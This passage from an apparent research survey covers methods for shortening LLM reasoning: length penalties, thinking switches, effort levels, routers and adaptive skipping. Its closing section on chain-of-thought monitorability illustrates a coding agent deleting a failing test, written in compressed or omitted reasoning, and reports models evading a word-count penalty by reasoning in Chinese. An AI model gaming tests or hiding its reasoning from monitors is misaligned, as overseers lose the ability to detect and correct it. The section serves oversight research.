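| AMC 2023 | 89.8%, 6,385 | 90.3%, 7,256 | 93.0%, 3,090 |
| MATH500 | 92.1%, 3,994 | 92.1%, 5,006 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

GR³ used 28% fewer tokens than plain GRPO on AIME 2024 and 65% fewer on MATH500, and was more accurate on both. On programming problems, it also used fewer tokens but scored slightly lower for this model, with 41.6% on LiveCodeBench compared with 42.4% for plain GRPO.

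Li and colleagues suggest that shorter responses help the model learn because the reward falls on fewer irrelevant tokens. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. The comparison with plain GRPO is still useful because it separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of further training.

### Training on solvable problems without a penalty

Fatemi and colleagues argue that a length penalty may be unnecessary. In their theory, PPO lengthens responses when answers are wrong and shortens them when answers are correct. They therefore propose two training phases. The model first learns from hard problems, and its responses may grow longer. It then trains on a small set of problems that it can solve at least sometimes, with a reward for correctness alone. They report that the second phase shortens responses considerably while accuracy stays about the same or improves.

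Arora and Zanette's experiments provide some independent support. In a run with $\alpha$ at 0, which has no length penalty, responses got shorter on both MATH500 and AIME. Training responses could be up to 32,000 tokens long, so a tight limit doesn't explain the change. They suspect that their training problems may have been too easy for the model, which is what Fatemi and colleagues' theory requires. They also suggest that responses may have shortened because the models had learned to reason only by imitation, without any earlier reinforcement learning.

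The plain GRPO run by Li and colleagues is less encouraging. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, it lengthened responses on MATH500 by a quarter, from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, with no change in accuracy. The model already solved 92% of these problems, so the growth looks like the length shift that Wu, Chen and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues' formula for GRPO doesn't divide by response length, so if their software followed it, length normalization can't have caused the growth, though some of the growth may have come from the few problems the model still got wrong.

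Responses on AIME shrank in the same run, perhaps because of the 16,384-token limit in training. So extra training without a penalty can shorten responses, but not reliably, and it may have opposite effects on easy and hard tests.

### Penalizing only the unneeded text

All the penalties described so far give one score to a whole response. When a response loses reward for being long, training makes every token in it less likely, including those in which the model explored the problem and found the answer. DECS, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is meant to address this problem.

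Li and colleagues argue that this is hard to avoid when most of the responses in a group earn the full reward. In that case, they approximate the group's average reward by the average for its correct responses. For a small $\alpha$, the advantage of a correct response is then proportional to

$$-(\ell-\bar{\ell}_c)$$

where $\bar{\ell}_c$ is the average length of the correct responses. On this approximation, any correct response longer than that average gets a negative advantage, however small the penalty. This always holds when every response in the group is correct. Suppose a group consists of four correct responses of 500, 600, 700 and 1,400 tokens, and the longest spends 900 tokens on a false start and its correction before repeating the answer for another 500. The update discourages the useful correction just as much as the repetition.

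Researchers at Amazon used a more selective penalty, which applied only to tokens after the first correct answer. It shortened responses by 28% for models with 8 billion parameters and 40% for models with 32 billion, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively.

Those losses are unsurprising, since Qwen3-8B and QwQ also became less accurate when they stopped checking their first answers. A penalty that allowed one more check might avoid much of the loss, as allowing one more check did for QwQ on MATH500.

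### How wrong answers cause collapse

Wu, Xu and colleagues used about 200,000 GPU hours to compare ways to shorten reasoning. In most of their experiments, they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct response within a target length of 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. Responses could run to 16,000 tokens.

With this reward and three others, training went through two stages. Average response length first dropped quickly, from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. It then levelled off, and accuracy recovered as the model learned to reason better within its new length. A developer who stopped training after the first stage would overestimate how much accuracy is lost by shortening responses.

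The researchers then changed which of the failed responses took part in the update. "Long" here means longer than the target:

| Responses left out of the update | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Shorter responses and stable training |
| All wrong ones | Collapse to very short responses |
| Long correct ones and short wrong ones | Collapse to very short responses |
| All long ones | Very long responses, almost all wrong |
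| Long correct ones | Slightly longer responses and higher accuracy |

In both cases of collapse, every short response in the update was correct, so the model could raise its reward by writing less and got no signal that short answers can be wrong. Kimi k1.5's reward can cause a similar problem, because when every answer in a group is wrong, the shorter ones get positive advantages. When the researchers left out all the long responses, they removed the penalty for exceeding the target length, and the model eventually exceeded it.

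The difficulty of the training problems mattered just as much. Wu, Xu and colleagues split the problems into an easier group, which the model solved more than half the time, and a harder group. Training on the harder group alone made responses collapse and lowered accuracy on several tests. In one example, the model stopped double-checking its work. Training on the easier group was stable and led to about the same accuracy on AIME 2025 as training on all the problems.

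The paper attributes the collapse partly to a length penalty on wrong responses, but this reward is 0 for a wrong response of any length. Its other explanation is more convincing. On hard problems, correct responses within the target length are rare, and GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. A few short successes, some of them perhaps lucky guesses, can then dominate the update.

Dropping the separate length target and cutting off every training response at 4,000 tokens gave the best balance between length and accuracy. Correct responses were usually shorter than wrong ones, so training still favoured short responses without explicitly rewarding them. Using more rollouts per question also helped but required more computation. A target that adapted to the current length of the model's correct responses gave higher accuracy under a tight test limit, but not under a generous one, and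 training became less stable.

### Results on harder tests

Wu, Xu and colleagues applied these lessons to six Qwen3 models, using the easier problems and 24 rollouts per question. They tested the models on AIME 2025 and report both average accuracy and pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts:

| Model | Average accuracy | Pass@8 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
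| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,700 → 11,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |

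Responses became 23% to 47% shorter, and average accuracy never fell. But pass@8 fell for the last three models in the table, by one or two problems out of 30. These drops are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, shorter training responses may make a model more consistent but reduce the variety of approaches it tries, which would matter to anyone who samples many answers.

The table compares each model with its earlier self, so it can't show what the same amount of training would have achieved without a limit. Li and colleagues ran that comparison on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which started at 30.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.9% on MATH500. After 800 steps, the results were:

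| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Correct answers count only within 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Correct answers count only within 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The 4,000-token model was both briefer and more accurate than its starting point. However, it scored 8.5 points lower on AIME than the model trained with plain GRPO, and less than one point lower on MATH500. Many papers report the comparison with the starting point, which understates how much accuracy is lost by shortening the reasoning.

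The table also shows why an easier test can miss a loss in accuracy. Most MATH500 problems can be solved within 4,000 tokens, but a model that needs 10,000 tokens for an AIME problem can't learn to solve it if the reward treats solutions that long as failures. Published models trained by other teams show a similar difference between the two tests. Li and colleagues tested DLER-R1-7B, another model trained for brevity from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It scored 93.2% on MATH500, one point above its starting model, but 49.5% on AIME 2024, three points below it. It used about a quarter as many tokens on AIME as its starting model, so some users would accept the lower score.

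### What easy savings imply about the original length

If a few hundred steps of training can remove a third or more of a model's reasoning with little loss of accuracy, the model evidently didn't need all of that text. Li and colleagues' tests of different penalty strengths support this. When they lowered the penalty strength $\alpha$ below 0.33, responses got longer but accuracy didn't consistently improve. A very strong penalty, with $\alpha$ at 1, did limit the gains from training. So only some of the text mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the view that responses grow only because longer reasoning is more accurate.

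Training changes what a model writes as well as how much, so the savings don't mean that the original model could simply have stopped sooner. A response half as long may contain nearly all the same steps. Wu, Xu and colleagues compared responses before and after their training and found that the model had dropped phrases such as "Let me think", stopped restating the problem and put its formulas directly into the calculation.

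Experiments on shortening responses don't show that the long responses were useless during training. A model may need to explore at length before it can learn which steps to keep. *Ring-Zero* makes this assumption and lets responses grow before condensing them. Most shortening experiments start with models that already reason well, so they can't test this assumption. Length penalties may have quite different effects on models that are still learning to reason.

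Starting from the R1-Distill models also limits what these experiments can show about why responses grew. Those models learned to reason by imitation, so they may have copied any unneeded text in their responses. A length penalty would also shorten that text whether it first came from a length bias in the loss, a habit learned on hard problems, or a useful skill applied too widely.

Wu, Xu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but responses to programming problems also became shorter, and training on easier problems shortened responses on AIME. Length habits evidently spread between subjects and levels of difficulty when training shortens responses. They probably also spread when training lengthens responses, as the habit view holds.

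## Letting the model or the user decide how much to reason

Most length penalties push a model towards brevity on every question. A more selective approach keeps long reasoning for the questions that need it, but then someone or something has to pick those questions. Developers have tried four arrangements:

- The user turns reasoning on or off with a switch.
- The user picks an effort level, such as low or high.
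- A router, which is a separate program, sends each question to one of several models.
- The model decides for itself.

The first and last usually rely on a hybrid model, a single model that can answer either with or without a chain of thought.

### The switch in Qwen3

Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, lets users switch between having the model reason first and having it answer directly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team first taught its larger models to reason, then to answer directly. To teach reasoning, it fine-tuned them on long worked examples and then ran GRPO on 3,995 hard problems. Over 170 steps, GRPO raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1%.

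In the next stage, the team combined the two modes by fine-tuning the model on responses with and without reasoning. The reasoning examples were the model's own responses to problems from the first stage. The examples without reasoning covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-play, and each contained an empty reasoning section. A flag in the prompt, /think or /no_think, determines whether the model reasons. In a long conversation the latest flag applies, and without a flag the model reasons.

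The team had removed any first-stage problems that an older model could answer without a chain of thought, so at these stages the model had few easy problems to learn brief reasoning from. This may be one reason Qwen3-235B-A22B spent more than 1,600 thinking tokens on the simple questions in OptimalThinkingBench.

The value of the switch depends heavily on the task. The report gives these scores for Qwen3-235B-A22B:

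| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 89.2 | 92.7 |
| MATH-500 | 91.2 | 98.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 81.5 |

Qwen3 also accepts a token budget. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence stating that the user's time is limited and that the model must now answer. The Qwen team did not train the model for this, but reports that it could answer from unfinished reasoning once it had learned both the thinking and non-thinking modes. The model does not plan for the budget, though, so a limit of 2,000 tokens may cut it off halfway through a calculation.

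A reasoning budget of zero isn't always the same as switching reasoning off. For Qwen3.8-27B and some of Google's Gemma models, the prompt for thinking mode differs from the ordinary one even when the thought is empty. When *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested these open models on questions about images and video, they were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with an empty thought in thinking mode than with thinking switched off.

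### Why Qwen separated the modes

In July 2025, three months after launching its hybrid models, Qwen's team stopped updating them and released separate models for direct answers and for reasoning. The team said training them separately would give better quality.

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that the hybrid Qwen3-235B-A22B, with reasoning off, did worse on business tasks than the older and smaller Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model that replaced it for direct answers went to the top of the ranking. The replacement also had further training, so this result doesn't show that combining the two modes caused the hybrid's weakness.

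*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the reasoning and non-reasoning modes mix, from tests of the hybrid Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. With reasoning off, the model's answers still averaged 4,636 tokens and 2.5 reflections, compared with 11,596 tokens and 45.9 reflections with reasoning on. Evidently, a model can still work through a problem in its answer when its reasoning section is empty.

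The paper proposes separating the reasoning-on and reasoning-off modes in the model's architecture. In Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy with reasoning off from 20.7% to 40.0% and cut reflections to 0.4 per answer. But with reasoning on, responses grew to 31,733 tokens and accuracy fell slightly. The researchers did not test the same fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B without the new architecture, so the changes may have come from the training data.

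Reinforcement learning can blur the modes too. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that the training moves a model towards its thinking mode. Among responses to the same question, the ones GRPO reinforced were more like thinking-mode responses than the ones it penalized. A single update using only the positive advantages moved the model in that direction, and so did one using only the negative advantages. The ability view predicts this if responses in the thinking style are correct more often. The habit view also predicts that the style will then appear where it isn't wanted.

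Some developers merge two models to build a hybrid that can respond with or without reasoning. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the weights of a reasoning model and an ordinary one. The merged model worked reasonably well but confused the two modes and sometimes failed to close its reasoning section, so the team fine-tuned it on both kinds of response.

Qwen later returned to offering thinking and non-thinking modes in one model. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests models from the Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 generations with thinking on and off. Qwen3.8-27B adds an effort setting.

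### Three effort levels in Ring-Zero

*Ring-Zero* trained effort levels in its third stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers sorted the training questions into three tiers by difficulty. Each tier had its own system prompt (an instruction placed before the question) and a limit of 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, at which responses were cut off. The loss was divided by response length, as in the second stage. After training, a user sets the effort level by choosing the system prompt.

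| Level | Average tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% | 70.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 72.7% |

On AIME 2026, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium added 22 points and used about 5,700 more tokens. Going from medium to high added 0.6 points and used another 12,700 tokens, though it raised the score more on HMMT, a harder contest.

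Training three levels together lowered the model's scores at the high level by 1.8 points on AIME 2026 and 2.6 points on HMMT. Before this stage, with the same extension of its context window, the model had scored 93.2% and 81.0%. The researchers blame a shortage of very long training examples and interference from the two shorter levels, but they did not test these causes separately.

Because each prompt was paired in training with questions of matching difficulty, the model learned little about handling easy questions at the high level. The prompt specifies how much to write, so the user still has to judge how much reasoning a question needs.

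### Controls in commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all moved from exact token budgets or simple switches towards effort levels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with about five or six effort settings each, as Raschka (2026) describes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. The highest setting, Ultra, uses about as much effort as the one below it but divides the work among four subagents, so the settings control more than the length of one chain of thought.

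Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, let developers set a token budget for reasoning. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to reason and for how long. The effort level makes it more or less likely to reason. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also took a token budget, which Gemini 3 replaced with named thinking levels in November 2025.

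A named level is easier to choose than a number of tokens, and it lets the model write less on an easy question. However, the user can be less certain what the bill will be.

### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to remove the choice by adding a router to ChatGPT that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said the router directed messages based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The company trained the router on signals from real use, including when people switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct.

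The router failed for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Within a week, OpenAI added a menu that let users choose between automatic routing, the fast model and the reasoning model. In December 2025, it removed automatic routing from the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Users on those plans then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

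Reasoning is slow and expensive, so a company with hundreds of millions of free users could have reasons to make it optional even if its router judged difficulty well. The retreat does show a weakness of hidden routing, since a person who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the router picked the wrong model.

### AdaptThink

A model that decides how much to reason has to learn when it can safely skip the chain of thought. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains this choice with reinforcement learning. The researchers first made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B skip its reasoning by forcing it to close the reasoning section immediately. It stayed about as accurate as with full reasoning on the three easiest of MATH500's five difficulty levels.

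Their goal is to skip reasoning as often as possible without making the model less accurate than it was at the start. Turning that constraint into a reward gives each response the advantage

$$A=\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{skipped}]+R-\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's accuracy on that question, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for skipping. With $\delta$ at 0.05, training favours skipping if it costs less than five points of accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time with reasoning, it should skip when it would be right 87% of the time without, and reason when it would be right only 80% of the time.

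Ordinary GRPO can't teach this because the original model always reasons, so none of its sampled responses earn the bonus for skipping. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token of each response. In half of the rollouts it closes the reasoning section, and in the other half it is a word such as "Alright" that begins a long chain of thought. Both modes stay in the training data throughout, so the model can't get permanently stuck in one.

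The size of the bonus controls how often the model skips. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the results included these:

| $\delta$ | Skipped, GSM8K | Skipped, MATH500 | Skipped, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | 31.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | 26.7% |

With no bonus, the model skipped reasoning on half of MATH500 and almost never on AIME, so it had learned to treat the two benchmarks differently. Zhang and colleagues infer that skipping has an advantage of its own on simple problems. Clipping could account for part of the effect. At first the model begins nearly every response by reasoning, far above the 50% rate in the forced sample, so clipping stops the update from encouraging reasoning further but still lets it encourage skipping. If both modes do better than the original model, the update then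 moves the model towards using them equally often.

The larger bonuses hurt performance on hard problems. With a bonus of 0.1, the model skipped most AIME problems and scored below the 29.4% it had reached before training.

### Thinkless

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, give the model two special tokens, one to start a short response and one to start a long one. They first fine-tune R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a short and a long response to each question. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long responses, and an ordinary mathematics model wrote the short ones. After fine-tuning, the model can write both kinds and is about equally likely to choose either.

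Reinforcement learning then trains the model to choose between a short and a long response. The reward is 1 for a correct short response, $1-\gamma$ for a correct long one, and −1 for a wrong answer of either length. If $\gamma$ were 0.1 and long responses were correct 90% of the time, short responses would get a higher average reward if they were correct more than 85.5% of the time.

Under ordinary GRPO, the model soon collapsed into one mode because of length normalization. The first token of each response marks the mode, and, as in Liu and colleagues' account of long wrong answers, it gets a weaker push in a longer response. If short responses take 500 tokens and long ones 5,000, the update pushes the short mode up or down ten times as hard as the long one. A run of early successes or failures with short responses can therefore commit the model to one mode before it has learned which questions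 suit short responses.

Fang and colleagues fix this by giving the announcing token a constant weight of 1/1,000, regardless of response length, and averaging over the remaining tokens as usual.

Both methods started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, though the two teams measured slightly different starting scores:

| Method | Test | Responses with long reasoning | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
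| AdaptThink | GSM8K | 13% | 79.0% → 83.1% | 978 → 480 |
| AdaptThink | MATH500 | 23% | 80.6% → 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 |
| AdaptThink | AIME 2024 | 60% | 29.4% → 31.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 |
| Thinkless | GSM8K | 13% | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 |
| Thinkless | MATH500 | 52% | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 |
| Thinkless | AIME 2024 | 100% | 28.0% → 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 |

Both models reasoned more often on harder tests. Thinkless reasoned on every AIME problem and still used 61% fewer tokens, so some of its savings must have come from shortening its long responses rather than from skipping reasoning. It also lost more than four points on MATH500, where the decision whether to reason is less obvious than on grade-school or olympiad problems.

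AdaptThink was trained only on mathematics, but its choices about when to reason generalized to MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The 7-billion-parameter version skipped reasoning on only 16% of the questions, which was appropriate because the original model lost 12 points when forced to skip reasoning.

### CODA

A choice between two modes is coarse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, let length vary continuously and treat it as a purchase. If $P(n)$ is the chance of a correct answer with $n$ tokens and each token costs $\lambda$, the best length is the one at which

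$$\frac{dP}{dn}=\lambda$$

so that one more token adds exactly as much as it costs. (Other teams with a first author named Wu wrote *Anti-Length Shift*, *When More is Less* and *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*.)

The model can't observe this curve, so CODA uses the success rate of the group as a substitute. With $s$ as the share of correct rollouts, it sets two weights:

$$w_{\text{easy}}=\max\left(0,\frac{s-0.75}{0.25}\right),\qquad w_{\text{hard}}=\max\left(0,\frac{0.25-s}{0.25}\right)$$

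and gives each response the reward

$$R\,\Big(1+(0.2\,w_{\text{hard}}-0.2\,w_{\text{easy}})\,\sigma(\tilde{\ell})\Big)$$

where $\tilde{\ell}$ is the response's length relative to its group and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. Suppose a response is correct and of average length, so that $\sigma$ is 0.5. It earns 0.9 if all 16 rollouts are correct, 1.05 if only two are, and exactly 1 if between a quarter and three-quarters are. A wrong response always earns 0.

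Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with this reward, with plain GRPO, and with Arora and Zanette's length penalty:

| Test | Plain GRPO | Length penalty | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.5%, 825 tokens | 92.5%, 391 | 92.5%, 311 |
| MATH | 87.8%, 2,270 | 87.5%, 1,801 | 87.6%, 1,700 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.6%, 8,077 | 25.4%, 7,327 | 29.6%, 8,023 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.1%, 7,389 | 20.8%, 6,247 | 22.9%, 7,275 |

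On easy problems, CODA saved as many tokens as the length penalty did, and on hard ones it kept GRPO's accuracy. But its AIME responses weren't longer than GRPO's, so the length bonus seems to have had little effect there. The benefit probably comes from not penalizing length on hard problems.

The bonus has to depend on correctness. When the researchers also gave it for wrong answers, the model wrote much longer responses but became no more accurate on AIME 2025.

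### Comparing the longer and shorter halves

*To Think or Not to Think* disputes CODA's assumption that extra tokens help most on the hardest questions. It found that length was related to accuracy mainly on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, the same range in which CODA applies no length term.

The paper's own method, called CARE, makes no assumption about difficulty. It samples 16 responses to a question, sorts them by length, and compares the accuracy of the eight shortest with that of the eight longest. The reward for a response of $\ell$ tokens is then

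$$y+d\cdot\frac{\ell}{L_{\max}}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, and $L_{\max}$ is the length limit. The sign $d$ is +1 if the longer half was more accurate, −1 if the shorter half was, and 0 if they tied.

Averaged over AIME 2025, AIME 2026, HMMT 2026 and MATH500, the results were as follows:

| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
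| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,371 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

The gains are real, but the signal behind them is noisy. Even if length had no effect on a question that the model solves half the time, two sets of eight responses would differ in accuracy about 80% of the time, and CARE would reward or penalize length because of that difference. When the researchers recomputed the sign from eight of the 16 responses, it matched the original in about three-quarters of the cases where the original wasn't zero. These errors occur in both directions, so they may largely cancel out over many questions.

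The sign also can't separate cause from effect, since failed attempts may run long because the model is already stuck.

CARE also gives its length bonus to wrong responses, which CODA's experiment suggests is harmful. With a limit of 6,144 tokens, a wrong response of 6,000 tokens can receive a reward of 0.98, almost as much as the 1.08 for a correct response of 500 tokens. CARE gives the bonus only when the longer half of the responses was more accurate, which presumably limits the harm.

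### Judging difficulty in advance

CODA and CARE measure difficulty during training by sampling 16 answers to each question. In use, the model gets only one attempt and must choose a reasoning mode before it starts working on the question.

Models carry information about a problem's difficulty before they write their first token. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict difficulty from a model's internal activity at that point. They used about 4,000 problems from American school contests, with human difficulty measured from students' results. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with human difficulty (0.83 to 0.87) but much less with the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

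The prediction got worse as the model reasoned more. The last two columns below come from a separate test on other math problems, where the model's answer was the most common of five. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a solved problem above an unsolved one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Effort setting of GPT-OSS-20B | Correlation with human difficulty | Correlation with own success | Problems solved | AUROC |
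|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 | 86.6% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 | 91.4% | 0.70 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 | 92.0% | 0.64 |

Some of this decline may come from how it was measured. The researchers sampled only five responses per problem from this model, and when most problems score five out of five, there is little variation to predict. A more flexible probe also recovered much of the loss in the second test, reaching 0.76 at high effort.

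Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning tracked how hard problems are for humans more closely than how often the model solved them. The model wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it solved them reliably. This suggests that one source of overthinking is that a model responds to how hard a question looks rather than how hard it is for that model.

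The wording of a question gives similar clues. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) had two models sort problems into easy, medium and hard from the text alone. Both did worst on the medium problems, which they often mistook for easy or hard ones. *Thinkless* reports a comparable weakness in a router built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The router sent 2% of GSM8K problems to the reasoning model and still scored 85.9%. But it sent fewer than half of the AIME problems to that model and scored 16.7%, compared with 27.3% for Thinkless.

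Whether to reason depends on the difference in accuracy between the reasoning and non-reasoning modes, which most probes don't estimate. Even a perfect forecast of success would not settle the decision, just as it would not settle whether to stop early. AdaptThink's training does compare the two modes, which may be why a simple choice of first token works as well as it does.

Skipping reasoning on a hard question is also a worse mistake than reasoning about an easy one, because it can lead to a wrong answer rather than just wasted tokens. Qwen3-235B-A22B would score 57 points lower on AIME 2025 if it never reasoned. A developer who is unsure of the model's judgement about when to reason therefore has good cause to let it reason too often.

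Rough difficulty estimates can still cut costs substantially when most questions are easy. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route problems among several models and matched the best model's accuracy on MATH at 70% lower cost. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) also estimates difficulty from internal activity before any text appears, and uses the estimate to adjust how much the model reasons.

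A model could also decide shortly after it starts reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe predicting the outcome reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning, though it needed more tokens on hard problems. Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, so the probe was probably detecting the question's difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that few studies of such probes control for difficulty. This is a serious problem for detecting when a chain of thought is going wrong, but it matters less for choosing a mode, since that choice depends partly on difficulty.

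## Shorter reasoning and human oversight

Length penalties and effort settings save money by shortening a model's reasoning, but they could also make the model harder to supervise. Developers read chains of thought, usually with the help of another model, for signs that a model is deceiving someone or planning something unsafe, and shorter reasoning may leave out those signs.

### Why developers read chains of thought

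The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this property monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers now commonly have one model review another's actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

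The serial argument for long reasoning also gives a reason to monitor it. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, a monitor that reads them sees at least part of how the model reached its answer. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this opportunity may not last, because it depends on how developers currently train models. For example, more reinforcement learning could make the text harder for people to read.

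### Three ways to write less

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two qualities of a chain of thought. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow it. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Pressure to write less can affect these differently. Suppose a programming agent has to make a failing test pass and decides to delete the test:

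| Effect of the pressure | Text before the deletion | Legible? | Reasoning present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "It still fails. Let me think again. Fixing the parser would take a while, so I'll just delete the test." | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer redundant words | "Fixing the parser is slow. Delete the test." | Yes | Yes |
| Compressed style | "prsr slow, rm tst" | Barely | Yes |
| Unwritten reasoning | "Next step." | Yes | No |

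The last three rows can't be distinguished by token count, and only the first of them is harmless. The shortened responses that Wu, Xu and colleagues examined had lost phrases such as "Let me think" and mostly fit that first row. AdaptThink trains a model to write no chain of thought on some questions.

### Longer reasoning and longer training

OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. (Guan, Li and colleagues, who studied when reasoning should stop, are a different team.) In one kind of test, the researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint at an answer, and look for cases in which the model's answer changes. A monitor then reads the chain of thought and has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer. In its simplest form, the score is

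$$\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the first and clears 90% of the second scores 0.72. One that flags responses at random scores at most 0.25.

OpenAI's study found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, which makes sense because a longer chain has more places where an influence on the model could show up. The study also found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability.

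Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked the same kind of score while training two small models with GRPO, rewarding only accuracy and format. When they trained on mathematics problems, the score rose by 0.11 within the first 300 steps, but 500 steps later it was 0.04 below that peak. The score rose more when the training data included instructions to follow. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better monitorability.

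They also varied the response limit during training for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The average score fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limits gave slightly better accuracy. They suggest that longer limits encourage diffuse, redundant reasoning that is harder to monitor.

This is compatible with OpenAI's finding. OpenAI's researchers varied how long a model reasons after training, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied the conditions under which it learned to reason. A model could learn to write clearer reasoning under a tight limit and still reveal more when it writes more. The scores for this small model are also close to what random flagging would achieve, so they may be weak evidence about models that a monitor can read well.

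A high score also doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer. Judging by attention weights, the answers of models with higher scores tended to depend less on the reasoning and more on the prompt. Such a model might mention a hint even if its chain of thought didn't guide its choice.

### What length penalties do to the text

Few experiments have measured how length penalties themselves affect legibility or faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier ones. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the word counter presumably counted very few. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026)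 predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks.

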